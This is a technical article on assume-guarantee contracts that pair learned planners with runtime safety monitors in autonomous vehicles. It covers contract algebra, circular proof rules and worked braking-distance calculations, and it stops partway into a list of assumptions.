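# Assume-guarantee contracts between learned planners and runtime safety monitors

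## Learned planners, safety monitors and contracts

Many autonomous machines use two components to decide what to do next. A planner proposes an action or sequence of actions, and a monitor checks the proposal against fixed rules. The monitor can block the action or substitute another before the machine moves. In recent systems the planner is often a neural network trained on data, while the monitor is a much smaller program written by hand.

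An assume-guarantee contract is a formal statement of what a component guarantees and under which assumptions about its surroundings. With one contract for the planner and one for the monitor, engineers can verify each component separately and then combine the results into a claim about the whole machine. The technique was developed for components whose intended behavior designers could write down, but nobody has a compact specification for a learned planner. This problem recurs in almost every part of the subject.

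Self-driving cars already have this division. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an onboard validation layer, separate from the driving model, that checks every trajectory the model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls the layer AI-based and lists reinforcement learning among its techniques, so it only partly resembles a hand-written rule checker. NVIDIA describes a closer match in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where an end-to-end learned system does the core driving and a classical safety system runs in parallel as a guardrail. Both accounts come from the companies themselves.

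### One control cycle in a car

In a simple example, a car is driving along a straight road with a stopped lorry some way ahead. At the start of each cycle, the car uses cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) to estimate its speed and the gap to the lorry. The planner uses this estimate to propose an action, such as a mild acceleration. The monitor receives both the estimate and the proposal. It predicts the speed and gap at the end of the cycle, a tenth of a second later, if the car carried out the proposal. It then calculates whether full braking from that point would still stop the car short of the lorry. If so, the monitor lets the acceleration through unchanged. If not, it discards the proposal and a fallback controller takes over, which in this car is a simple routine that brakes. After the car moves, the sensors take new readings and the cycle repeats.

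The monitor has to act before a collision becomes unavoidable. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it violates no constraint yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the constraints now from the smaller set of states from which a given controller can keep satisfying them forever. A state is recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the car safe from then on. The monitor must keep the car in recoverable states, so it will sometimes brake while the gap still looks comfortable to a passenger. An intervention is any instance of the monitor blocking or replacing a proposal.

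Hobbs and colleagues write the monitor as a function that takes the current state *x* and the desired input *u*<sub>des</sub>, here the proposed acceleration, and returns the actual input *u*<sub>act</sub>. The monitor should keep *u*<sub>act</sub> as close to *u*<sub>des</sub> as safety permits. The function doesn't depend on how the proposal was produced, so the proposal can come from a human or a network. For example, in May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system, which needed no model of the pilot, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

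### Why the pair resists verification as a whole

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, consider it likely intractable to prove the car safe by building a single model of sensors, planner, monitor, vehicle and road and showing that no run of the model ends in a collision. One reason is that a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels, with 256 levels per channel, can take 256<sup>1,800,000</sup> values, a number with more than four million digits, and the car processes many images on every trip. The parts also call for different kinds of mathematics, because a vehicle moves continuously, its braking software works in discrete steps, and the network is a long chain of arithmetic on pixels.

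Their remaining reason is that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of correctness for neural networks. Better algorithms or coarser models may make the size of the problem manageable, but they do not supply the specification that a proof requires, and "drives sensibly in traffic" is too vague to be one.

Retraining adds to the difficulty because a proof about the whole car holds for only one set of network weights. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a loop in which an automated critic flags poor driving, the company generates better alternatives as training data, and it deploys the improved driver after simulation tests and a safety review. The next release has different weights, so the old proof no longer applies, even if the new network drives better.

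A monitor whose correctness does not depend on the network avoids this problem. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying safety then becomes no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work when the controller changes. This is probably the strongest practical argument for the division. However, they also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself. The argument also covers only safety, and whether the retrained car still makes progress depends on the new network.

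### What it means to satisfy a contract

*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions in terms of sets. A run is one complete history of everything in the model: positions, speeds, sensor readings, proposals and brake commands. A property is the set of all runs that meet some criterion, such as "the car never touches the lorry". A component is the set of runs that are possible when it is operating. Two components together allow only the runs in both sets.

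A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*) of properties, the assumption and the guarantee. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, define satisfaction in one line. A component *M* satisfies the contract exactly when

*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*.

Every run that *M* allows and in which the assumption holds must also keep the guarantee. For the car's monitor, *A* might contain the runs in which the distance reading is never wrong by more than half a metre and the brakes work as specified, and *G* the runs without a collision. Proving the contract then means showing that a car with this monitor never hits the lorry as long as its distance readings and brakes meet those conditions.

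The same condition can be written as *M* ⊆ *G* ∪ ¬*A*, where ¬*A* is the set of runs in which the assumption fails. In every run of the component, either the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. Suppose mud on the sensor makes the lorry appear three metres further away than it is, and the car hits it. The run lies in ¬*A*, so the monitor has satisfied its contract despite the collision. The same is true in *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components. It counts a run as satisfying a contract if the assumption implies the guarantee on that run, and an implication with a false premise is true.

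In the extreme case, no run meets the assumption. One team might write that the car is always moving, and another that it begins every trip at a standstill. No run meets both conditions, so *M* ∩ *A* is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set. A proof tool will therefore accept a monitor that never brakes, or even one that accelerates into the lorry, because both satisfy the contract. Engineers who rely on a contract have to show separately that its assumption can hold and that it does hold where the car drives.

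Incer and colleagues make that duty explicit by including the environment in the definition. An environment of the contract is any component whose runs all lie in *A*, and *M* implements the contract if *M*, combined with any such environment, satisfies *G*. The test on *M* is the same as before, because the most permissive environment is *A* itself, but the definition adds a condition on everything else in the car.

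Discharging an assumption means showing that it holds because another component guarantees it. If the distance sensor has its own contract, which guarantees half-metre accuracy in dry weather, that guarantee discharges the monitor's assumption about readings, but dry weather becomes an assumption that still has to be shown. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a car must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle assumes that the image classifier has output "red". The classifier's contract guarantees the right label only for images close enough to known training images, in regions where a solver has confirmed that the label does not change. For all other images the assumption remains undischarged, and they propose run-time guards that detect such inputs and trigger a fail-safe action. No component can guarantee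 the weather or the grip of the road, so the system as a whole always has some undischarged assumptions.

### Safety and progress

Guarantees are of two kinds, safety and progress, and the difference matters a good deal for a monitor. A safety property states that something bad never happens. A progress property, called a liveness property in the literature, states that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both precisely. If a run violates a safety property, it does so by some finite point, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. "The car never touches the lorry" is a safety property, because any contact happens at a particular time and place. A liveness property is one that every finite run can still satisfy if it continues in the right way. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property, since a car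 that has stood at a junction for an hour may still get there.

Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "The car arrives within thirty minutes" is a safety property under this definition because, if the car has not arrived after thirty minutes, nothing that happens later can satisfy the requirement. Engineers often call such a requirement bounded liveness, which is reasonable because it still requires the car to do something. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the car arrives without a collision" combines avoiding a collision (safety) with eventually arriving (liveness).

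A monitor can detect that a proposal is about to break a safety property, but it can never detect that a progress property without a deadline has failed, because it observes only a finite history and the progress could still happen later. If the contract covers only collisions, the monitor can meet its guarantee by keeping the car stopped behind a parked lorry forever.

### Promises in both directions

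The planner and the monitor therefore each need a contract. The monitor guarantees safety under assumptions about sensing (how far a reading can be off), timing (the check finishes within the cycle and the command reaches the brakes) and physics (how hard the car can brake, and what the lorry might do). It assumes nothing about the planner. Hobbs and colleagues state that the defining merit of a verified monitor is that the system stays safe for all time whatever the main controller proposes. They add that real machines deviate from their models, and that a significant deviation invalidates the safety guarantee. The guarantee thus depends on the physical assumptions rather than on the planner.

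The planner's contract guarantees progress, but it has to assume that the monitor intervenes only under stated conditions, for instance only when the proposed acceleration would take the car out of the recoverable states. If the monitor braked in every cycle, the car would make no progress under any planner. To discharge the assumption, the monitor's contract must guarantee both safety and that the monitor intervenes only under those conditions.

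| | Monitor | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees | No collision; every proposal that leaves the car in a recoverable state goes through | The car eventually reaches its destination |
| Assumes about the world | Bounded sensor error, bounded delay, sufficient braking force | A passable route exists and obstacles clear sooner or later |
| Assumes about the other component | Nothing | Interventions occur only when a proposal would leave the recoverable states |

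In this arrangement, the planner's promise depends on the monitor's, but not the reverse. Engineers who prefer a less cautious monitor might let it assume, say, that successive proposals never differ by more than a fixed amount. If the planner kept to that limit only when the monitor behaved in certain ways, each promise would depend on the other, and such circular reasoning is sound only under extra conditions.

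The planner's guarantee is also harder to prove than the monitor's. The monitor is a short program built around a stopping-distance calculation, so proving its guarantee is ordinary engineering. The planner is a trained network, and its guarantee is that it will keep proposing actions that pass the monitor's check and bring the car nearer to its goal. A monitor that avoids unnecessary interventions makes it possible for the planner to meet this guarantee, but doesn't prove that it will.

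### Origins

The ideas come from three fields that had little to do with learning. In the verification of concurrent programs, Owicki and Gries checked that each thread of a program preserves the assertions made about the others, and Jones then made a thread's assumptions about its environment an explicit part of its specification, as *Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* (2025) recounts. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, specified each process in a message-passing network by a pair of assertions. From 1986 on, Bertrand Meyer brought the word "contract" into software design with his programming language Eiffel, in which a caller must meet a routine's precondition and the routine must then meet its postcondition. Benveniste and colleagues defined contracts with car and aircraft makers in mind, who buy whole subsystems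 from suppliers and need to settle who is responsible for what. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) still uses their definition. The monitors come from control engineering. In the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, a certified decision module watches the plant and switches from a high-performance controller to a certified baseline controller when the plant is about to leave its safe region. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, combined the two lines of work. In their design, Simplex-style switches enforce the contracts of individual components, and assume-guarantee proofs derive the safety of the whole system from those contracts.

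## Rules for combining the two components' promises

Engineers use proof rules to combine separately verified promises. Most of these rules use a triple, written ⟨*p*⟩ *M* ⟨*q*⟩, which means that every run of component *M* that satisfies *p* also satisfies *q*. In set notation this is *M* ∩ *p* ⊆ *q*, so the triple means that *M* satisfies the contract (*p*, *q*). If the component needs no assumption, *p* is the set of all runs, written *true*.

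### The one-directional rule

The simplest rule allows one component to rely on the other, but not the reverse. It has two premises,

⟨*p*⟩ *M*<sub>1</sub> ⟨*q*⟩ and ⟨*true*⟩ *M*<sub>2</sub> ⟨*p*⟩,

and the conclusion ⟨*true*⟩ *M*<sub>1</sub> ∥ *M*<sub>2</sub> ⟨*q*⟩, where ∥ means that the two run together. The proof is short. Any run of the pair is a run of *M*<sub>2</sub>, so it satisfies *p*. It is also a run of *M*<sub>1</sub>, and a run of *M*<sub>1</sub> that satisfies *p* satisfies *q*. Nothing in this depends on when events happen, so *q* can be a progress property just as well as a safety property.

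In the car, *M*<sub>1</sub> is the planner and *M*<sub>2</sub> is the monitor. The assumption *p* is that the monitor intervenes only when a proposal would take the car out of the recoverable states, and *q* is that the car eventually arrives. The monitor can guarantee *p* only if its sensors and brakes work, and the planner also needs a passable route to guarantee *q*. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) gives a version of the rule that allows for such conditions. If ⟨*f*⟩ *M*<sub>2</sub> ⟨*h*⟩ and ⟨*h*⟩ *M*<sub>1</sub> ⟨*g*⟩ hold, then the pair guarantees *g* assuming *f*. Here *f* is the set of assumptions about the world, and *h* is *f* together with the monitor's promise.

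A rule is sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and complete if every true conclusion has a proof by the rule. The one-directional rule is both, but its completeness is almost trivial because, as *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) points out, one can always choose *M*<sub>2</sub> itself as the assumption *p*. The premise about *M*<sub>2</sub> is then automatically true, and the premise about *M*<sub>1</sub> is the original problem. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) makes the same choice to prove completeness for programs that exchange messages. The rule saves work only when *p* is much smaller than *M*<sub>2</sub> and still restricts *M*<sub>1</sub> enough.

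This is a good reason to let the planner rely on the monitor and not the other way round. The monitor is a short program, so even the trivial choice of *p* would be manageable. If the monitor relied on the planner, *p* would have to describe a neural network, whose only complete description is its weights.

### When each promise rests on the other

Sometimes each component's promise depends on the other's. Suppose the monitor brakes gently as long as successive proposals differ only slightly, and the planner changes its proposals only slightly as long as the monitor brakes gently. These two promises alone do not guarantee a smooth ride. In general, ⟨*p*<sub>2</sub>⟩ *M*<sub>1</sub> ⟨*p*<sub>1</sub>⟩ and ⟨*p*<sub>1</sub>⟩ *M*<sub>2</sub> ⟨*p*<sub>2</sub>⟩ do not imply that *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> both hold.

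This circular reasoning is unsound, as two copying components show. Let one component set *x* equal to *y*, and the other set *y* equal to *x*, in the same instant. If *y* is always 1, then so is *x*, and if *x* is always 1, then so is *y*. Both premises are true, yet *x* and *y* can both be 0 throughout, since each still copies the other. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (Maier, 2003) gives a simpler example, in which the components restrict nothing and *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the same property. Each premise then amounts to "*p* implies *p*", which does not establish that *p* is true.

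Two changes repair the argument. Let *x* and *y* both start at 1, and let each component copy the value that the other variable had one step earlier:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *y*(*t*) and *y*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*).

Both variables are 1 at step 0. If both are 1 at step *t*, each component copies a 1, so both are 1 at step *t* + 1. By induction they are 1 forever. This works because the delay makes each promise depend only on the other promise at earlier steps, and the starting values provide the base case. The smooth ride follows similarly if the first proposal and the first braking command are gentle and each component reacts only to what the other did in the previous cycle.

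Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, build time order into the contract by requiring the guarantee *M* to hold at least one step longer than the assumption *E*, instead of requiring only that *M* hold if *E* holds. For every *n* ≥ 0, if *E* holds for the first *n* states of a run, then *M* must hold for the first *n* + 1. The case *n* = 0 means that the starting values must satisfy *M* without relying on *E*. Neither component can then be the first to break its promise, because each can do so only after the other has broken the promise it relies on.

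The change also excludes some runs that the plain set definition accepts. Suppose the car hits the lorry after ten seconds and mud covers the sensor after twenty. Because the assumption fails at some point in the run, *M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G* accepts it, even though the sensor was working when the car crashed. Abadi and Lamport's definition rejects such a run. They also argue that the two definitions allow the same implementations in practice, since a component could take advantage of the difference only by predicting that its environment was about to violate the assumption. They prefer the stricter form because it leads to simpler rules for composition.

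A small example is a program that computes a greatest common divisor with two processes. One subtracts *b* from *a* whenever *a* is larger, and the other subtracts *a* from *b* whenever *b* is larger. In a more detailed design, the first process copies *b* into a private variable before it compares and subtracts, so it might subtract an outdated value. The first process is therefore correct only if *b* does not change while *a* is larger. The second process guarantees this, given a similar promise in return. Each process's proof needs only one fact about when the other may change a variable, not the other's full text.

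### Why the induction does not reach "eventually"

Now let *x* and *y* start at 0, with the same one-step delay, and let each component promise that its variable is eventually 1. If *y* is 1 at some step, *x* is 1 at the next, so the component that sets *x* keeps its promise if the other component does, and the same is true in reverse. Both premises hold, but the variables stay 0 forever. Abadi and Lamport, who use this pair of processes, explain that the induction proves an "always" promise by ruling out a first instant of failure, and a broken "eventually" promise has no such instant. They call these failures "sins of omission".

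In Abadi and Lamport's theorems, the safety parts of the guarantees must together imply each assumption, so in practice the assumptions have to be safety properties. The guarantees can still include progress. The planner's assumption that the monitor never intervenes needlessly is a safety property, because a needless intervention happens at a definite moment. The assumption that obstacles eventually clear is not, so they move such conditions into the guarantee. The planner then guarantees that if the obstacles clear, the car arrives.

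Some mutually dependent progress promises do have an order in time, which allows a different induction. McMillan (1999), in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, considers a processor in which instructions wait for operands that earlier instructions produce. His proof that operands eventually arrive has to assume that results eventually come back, and vice versa. However, the instruction that produces a value always enters the machine at least one time unit before the one that consumes it. The proof for an instruction that enters at time *t* can therefore assume the claim for all instructions that entered by *t* − 1. Because the induction is over entry times, it works no matter how long each instruction then waits.

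In McMillan's method, the user draws a graph showing which claims each proof relies on, and every cycle must contain at least one link with a one-step delay. For the processor, this left five checks of at most 20 state variables each, and the whole verification, for any number of registers and execution units, took 3.2 seconds of computing time. In *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, Rushby (2001) used the theorem prover PVS to confirm that a rule by McMillan is sound.

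The two copying components still fail under this method, as they should. At time 0 there are no earlier moments to rely on, so one would have to prove outright that *x* is eventually 1, which is false. A planner and a monitor could use the method only if their obligations were similarly ordered, for instance if reaching each waypoint depended on the monitor's behavior only at earlier waypoints.

### Execution order, delay and different rates

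The inductions above assume that "one step earlier" means the same thing for every component. On a real vehicle, the planner might run twice a second and the monitor ten times, possibly on different processors. For this case, the proofs by Phan and colleagues require each component to have an update period that is a whole number of ticks of a common clock, and to hold its outputs constant between updates. If one component writes a variable that another reads in the same tick, a fixed order must determine which runs first. The proofs also require that each component's execution time is negligible and that, wherever two components feed each other, one of the two connections has a delay of one tick.

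For the car, this means the planner writes its proposal, the monitor reads that same proposal, and the planner learns about any intervention one tick later. If the order were swapped, the monitor would check the previous proposal while the new one went to the wheels. Composition in this framework is therefore not commutative, so *M*<sub>1</sub> ∥ *M*<sub>2</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> ∥ *M*<sub>1</sub> can behave differently. The condition on execution time is an idealization. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 90 centimetres during a 30-millisecond check, and the monitor's safety margin must allow for that distance.

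Phan and colleagues add the update period *s* to the triple, so that ⟨*p*⟩ *M* [*s*] ⟨*q*⟩ means that if *p* holds at the start of an update period, *M* keeps *q* true through the end of that period. If a component keeps *p* true for one period without any assumption, induction over the periods shows that it always keeps *p* true, so the one-directional rule still applies. If the planner's period is five ticks (half a second) and the monitor's is one, the planner's triple can assume *p* only at the start of each planner period. The monitor acts five times before the planner's next update, so the proof of the planner's triple must account for how those actions affect *q*. When *q* involves variables of several parts with different periods, Phan and colleagues recommend using the shortest period.

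Composition rules also depend on whether components can change their outputs in the same step. Abadi and Lamport connect two queues, each with room for *N* items, and show that the pair behaves like one queue with room for 2*N* + 1, because the channel between them holds one more item. In a model where only one component may act at a time, this claim is false without an explicit assumption that the outputs of different components never change in the same step. A simultaneous change could violate what the second queue assumes about its inputs, and that queue could then output anything from the next step on. In a model that permits simultaneous steps, the claim holds without the added assumption. Such a model is probably more accurate for a planner and a monitor on separate processors. Alur and Henzinger (1999), in *Reactive Modules*, provide a common framework for components that move in lockstep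 and components that do not.

A difference in rates can also hide events between two readings. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (Mazo, Compton and colleagues, 2024) studies systems in which a slow upper layer plans in discrete steps and a fast lower layer controls continuous motion. Many continuous paths pass through the same sampled points, so a guarantee about the samples alone does not rule out a collision between samples. The paper's contracts therefore link each sequence of samples to the set of continuous paths that stay within a distance ε of each sample at its sampling time and within δ of the straight lines between samples. If the lower layer guarantees these two bounds, the upper layer can plan with points as long as it keeps at least those distances from obstacles.

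### What circular rules can and cannot prove

The circular rules that rest on induction are sound, but several of them are incomplete. Namjoshi and Trefler show this for McMillan's rule with an example in which two programs, each with a left and a right hand, juggle four tokens. In every step, a program's left hand takes the value of the other program's right hand, and its right hand takes the value of its own left hand. All four hands start full, so they stay full. Yet McMillan's rule cannot prove that both left hands are always full, because the next value of a left hand comes from a right hand, and the claim does not mention right hands. The rule can prove it if we add the claim that the right hands are always full.

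They also find a gap in Abadi and Lamport's decomposition rule. In their example, one component sets *x* to true again and again only because the other keeps setting *y* to true. The rule can't handle this dependence on progress because it admits only safety assumptions. The counterexample is small enough to check by hand. Abadi and Lamport had stated that their rule was complete, but added that this was of no significance, since decomposition helps only when each part works under a simple assumption. Their point about simple assumptions seems more useful in practice than the counterexample.

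Namjoshi and Trefler then construct a circular rule that is sound and complete. Besides the properties to be proved, *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub>, the rule uses two auxiliary properties, *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>. The proof about *M*<sub>1</sub> must show that, at every step, if *h*<sub>2</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> held at all earlier steps, then *h*<sub>1</sub> holds now, and *g*<sub>1</sub> holds now if *h*<sub>2</sub> does. The proof about *M*<sub>2</sub> is the same with the indices swapped. In the juggling example, *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> say that the right hands are full. The auxiliary properties need to mention only the variables that the two components share.

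However, the completeness proof again uses brute force, taking *h*<sub>1</sub> to describe everything *M*<sub>1</sub> can do at the shared variables. For a learned planner, that means every sequence of proposals the network could produce. The theorem guarantees that suitable auxiliary properties exist, but the difficulty with such a planner is finding them. Namjoshi and Trefler also show that any proof by their circular rule can be converted into a one-directional proof, and vice versa. Circular rules are therefore convenient for components that exchange messages, but they do not prove anything that one-directional rules cannot.

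Maier proves that the guessing is unavoidable. He considers circular rules with a side condition that excludes the unsound cases, and he requires that this condition can be checked on each component separately. He calls such a rule complete if the side condition holds whenever the premises and the conclusion do. No circular rule meets all three requirements.

In the car example, suppose one component allows the first braking only in cycle *i*, the other allows it only in cycle *j*, and both allow runs without any braking. The property is "the car never brakes". The circular premises are trivially true, since each component never brakes assuming that the car never brakes. The conclusion is true if *i* and *j* differ, because there is then no cycle in which both components allow the first braking, and false if they are equal. A sound and complete side condition must therefore determine whether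 *i* = *j*. If it consists of *r* yes-or-no tests on each component, there are at most 2<sup>*r*</sup> patterns of answers per component but infinitely many possible cycles, so two different cycles must produce the same answers. The condition then gives the same result for an unequal pair as for an equal one.

This is consistent with Namjoshi and Trefler, who use completeness in a different sense. They call a rule complete if, for every true conclusion, someone can *choose* auxiliary properties that make the premises true. Maier notes that his theorem shows why their kind of rule needs such properties. In the braking example, a suitable property would be "the first component brakes first in cycle *i* or not at all", which is the information that the simple tests lack. He reports that most existing circular rules were made for automatic verification tools, and that their designers concentrated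 on splitting a system into smaller checks rather than on completeness. In his view, which goal to favour depends on what the rule is for.

*Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) also avoids circular reasoning, but without an induction over time. In its rule, *M*<sub>2</sub> first guarantees a property by itself, *M*<sub>1</sub> guarantees a second property assuming the first, and *M*<sub>2</sub> guarantees the final result assuming the second, so no step assumes the result being proved.

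### Calculating with contracts

The proof rules combine claims about particular components. At the design stage, engineers may have only contracts, and they then need to know which contract the finished pair will satisfy. *Contracts for System Design*, by Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, gives a unified mathematical treatment of the operations needed to work this out, and Mazo and colleagues summarize these operations for sets of runs.

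The operations require contracts in saturated form, where *G* is replaced by *G* ∪ ¬*A*. This does not change which components satisfy the contract. A saturated contract is consistent if *G* is not empty, so that some component with at least one run can implement it, and compatible if *A* is not empty, so that it has a usable environment.

One contract refines another if it assumes less and guarantees more. For saturated contracts, (*A*′, *G*′) refines (*A*, *G*) when *A* ⊆ *A*′ and *G*′ ⊆ *G*. For example, a monitor contract that allows up to one metre of sensor error and guarantees a distance of at least two metres from a lorry refines one that allows up to half a metre of error and guarantees only that there is no contact. A component that implements the refining contract can replace one built for the original.

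The composition of two saturated contracts has the guarantee and the assumption

*G* = *G*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *G*<sub>2</sub>,

*A* = (*A*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>2</sub>) ∪ ¬*G*<sub>1</sub> ∪ ¬*G*<sub>2</sub>.

The formula for *G* follows from both components keeping their promises. The formula for *A* follows from what the rest of the world must provide. The rest of the world and the second component must together satisfy the first component's assumption, so each run of the rest of the world must lie in *A*<sub>1</sub> or outside *G*<sub>2</sub>. Likewise, each run must lie in *A*<sub>2</sub> or outside *G*<sub>1</sub>. Intersecting these two conditions gives the formula for *A*, provided that ¬*G*<sub>1</sub> ⊆ *A*<sub>1</sub> and ¬*G*<sub>2</sub> ⊆ *A*<sub>2</sub>. Saturation ensures both inclusions.

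A small version of the car shows the formula at work. Let *S* be the runs with accurate sensors, *U* the runs without needless interventions, and *D* the runs in which the car arrives. The monitor's contract is (*S*, *U*) and the planner's is (*U*, *D*). After saturation their guarantees are *U* ∪ ¬*S* and *D* ∪ ¬*U*. The composition then has

*G* = (*U* ∪ ¬*S*) ∩ (*D* ∪ ¬*U*),

*A* = (*S* ∩ *U*) ∪ (*S* ∩ ¬*U*) ∪ (*U* ∩ ¬*D*) = *S* ∪ (*U* ∩ ¬*D*).

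In every run with accurate sensors, *G* reduces to *U* ∩ *D*, which means that the monitor never intervenes needlessly and the car arrives. The planner's assumption about the monitor drops out because the monitor's contract discharges it. The leftover term *U* ∩ ¬*D* is harmless because it contains only runs that the planner's contract already excludes.

Skipping saturation gives a wrong answer. The same formula applied to the original guarantees yields *G* = *U* ∩ *D* and *A* = (*S* ∩ *U*) ∪ ¬*U* ∪ ¬*D*. If mud covers the sensor, the monitor brakes needlessly, and the car never arrives, both components have still kept their contracts because both assumptions failed. But this run lies in this *A* and not in this *G*, so the combined contract would guarantee an arrival that the components' contracts do not.

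The correct formula does not support the circular argument when applied to the two copying components without delay. The saturated guarantees are "*x* = 1 or *y* = 0" and "*y* = 1 or *x* = 0", and their intersection guarantees only that *x* equals *y*. The composed assumption excludes the case in which both are 0. The mutual assumption therefore remains undischarged and has to be supplied from outside the two components. Ben-Hafaiedh, Graf and Quinton (2010) give a condition under which circular reasoning may be used to check refinement between contracts.

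Two contracts can pass the compatibility test even when their components cannot operate together as both contracts assume. Suppose a monitor caps the speed at 20 kilometres per hour and the planner's contract assumes that the car reaches 30. The composed *A* is not empty, because it includes all runs in which the cap fails, but none of these can occur while the monitor works. It is more informative to check whether *A* ∩ *G*, which equals *A*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>2</sub> ∩ *G*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *G*<sub>2</sub>, contains any run. Here it is empty, so no run satisfies the assumptions and guarantees of both contracts.

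Composition also preserves refinement, so if a team replaces one contract with a refinement of it, the new composed contract refines the old composed contract. The calculation for the car therefore still holds after the team retrains the planner, as long as the new network satisfies the old contract or a refinement of it.

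## What the monitor promises and what it assumes

The composed contract for the car depends on the monitor's guarantee that the car never leaves the recoverable states, whatever the planner proposes. The proof of that guarantee comes from the Simplex architecture. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while the equipment ran, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend it as the run-time layer for machines that use foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current language and vision systems.

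### One pass through the loop

At each check, the monitor reads the car's speed and distance. It then calculates every state the car could reach before the next check, given the commands the planner might issue, rather than predicting a single next state from the planner's proposal. If all of those states are safe and recoverable, the planner keeps control until the next check. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over immediately.

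Safety follows by induction over the checks. Suppose the car is recoverable at some check. If the planner keeps control, the monitor has just verified that every state up to and including the next check is safe and recoverable. If the fallback controller takes over, it keeps the car safe and recoverable, by the definition of "recoverable". In both cases, the car stays safe until the next check and is recoverable at that check. A car that starts in a recoverable state therefore always stays safe. The proof assumes nothing about the planner except the range of commands it can issue.

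*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) proves a version of this theorem for a robot programming framework in which the fallback controller runs on its own schedule and may start up to one period late. The monitor therefore looks two periods ahead. Each passed check guarantees two safe periods, so if the next check fails, one safe period is left, and the fallback controller runs at least once within it. The planner gets control back only in a smaller set of states, from which no sequence of commands could take the robot out of the safe region within two periods. The fallback controller must eventually bring the robot into this set. Safety does not depend on that requirement, but without it the planner might never regain control.

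### The braking calculation

Let the car travel at speed *v* towards a stationary lorry at distance *d*. It can accelerate at up to *a* and brake at *b*, and the monitor checks every *T* seconds. In the worst case, the planner accelerates fully until the next check. The car then covers *vT* + *aT*²/2 and reaches the speed *v* + *aT*, from which full braking needs another (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*). The planner may therefore continue if

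*d* > *vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*).

Any weaker acceleration leaves the car slower and further from the lorry, so this case covers all the others. For a car at 10 m/s that accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s², the required distances are as follows.

| What the monitor allows for | Check every 0.1 s | Check every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Any acceleration up to 2 m/s² | 11.41 m | 17.35 m |
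| No acceleration | 11.0 m | 15.0 m |
| Any acceleration, and a distance reading up to 0.5 m too long | 11.91 m | 17.85 m |
| Any acceleration, and a fallback controller that starts up to one period late | 12.86 m | 25.40 m |

Suppose the lorry is 11.6 metres away and the monitor checks ten times a second. The distance exceeds the 11.41 metres the formula requires, so the planner keeps control, and it accelerates as hard as it can. At the next check the car is 10.59 metres from the lorry and moving at 10.2 m/s. The formula requires 11.85 metres at that speed, so the monitor switches to the fallback controller, which needs 10.40 metres to stop and halts the car 19 centimetres short of the lorry.

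The monitor could require less distance if it assumed that the planner would not accelerate. With half a second between checks, this assumption would reduce the required distance by 2.35 metres. Suppose the monitor relies on it and lets the planner continue when the car is 15.2 metres from the lorry, but the planner accelerates. Half a second later the car is 9.95 metres from the lorry at 11 m/s and needs 12.1 metres to stop, so it hits the lorry at about 4.6 m/s. To rule this out, someone would have to prove that the assumption holds for the network, and prove it again after each retraining.

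A limiter, a few lines of code between the planner and the motor that restrict every command to a permitted range, makes that proof unnecessary. Desai and colleagues treat the planner as a black box, but their theorem still requires all of its outputs to lie in the assumed set of commands, and a limiter guarantees this for any network. A limiter that always forbade acceleration would prevent a stopped car from ever moving, so the restriction should apply only where needed. At 10 m/s with half a second between checks, the monitor could allow any command beyond 17.35 metres, forbid acceleration between 15.0 and 17.35 metres, and brake below that.

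The remaining option is to accept the larger margin, which needs no promise and no extra code. This is reasonable when the monitor checks frequently. At ten checks a second, the planner's promise reduces the margin by only 41 centimetres, whereas going from two checks a second to ten reduces it by almost six metres. A monitor that sees the planner's proposal can also use the proposed acceleration in place of *a* in the formula, as in the control cycle at the start, if the car holds this command until the next check.

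### What a proof for every planner still assumes

Although the proof covers every planner, it applies to a real car only under five conditions:

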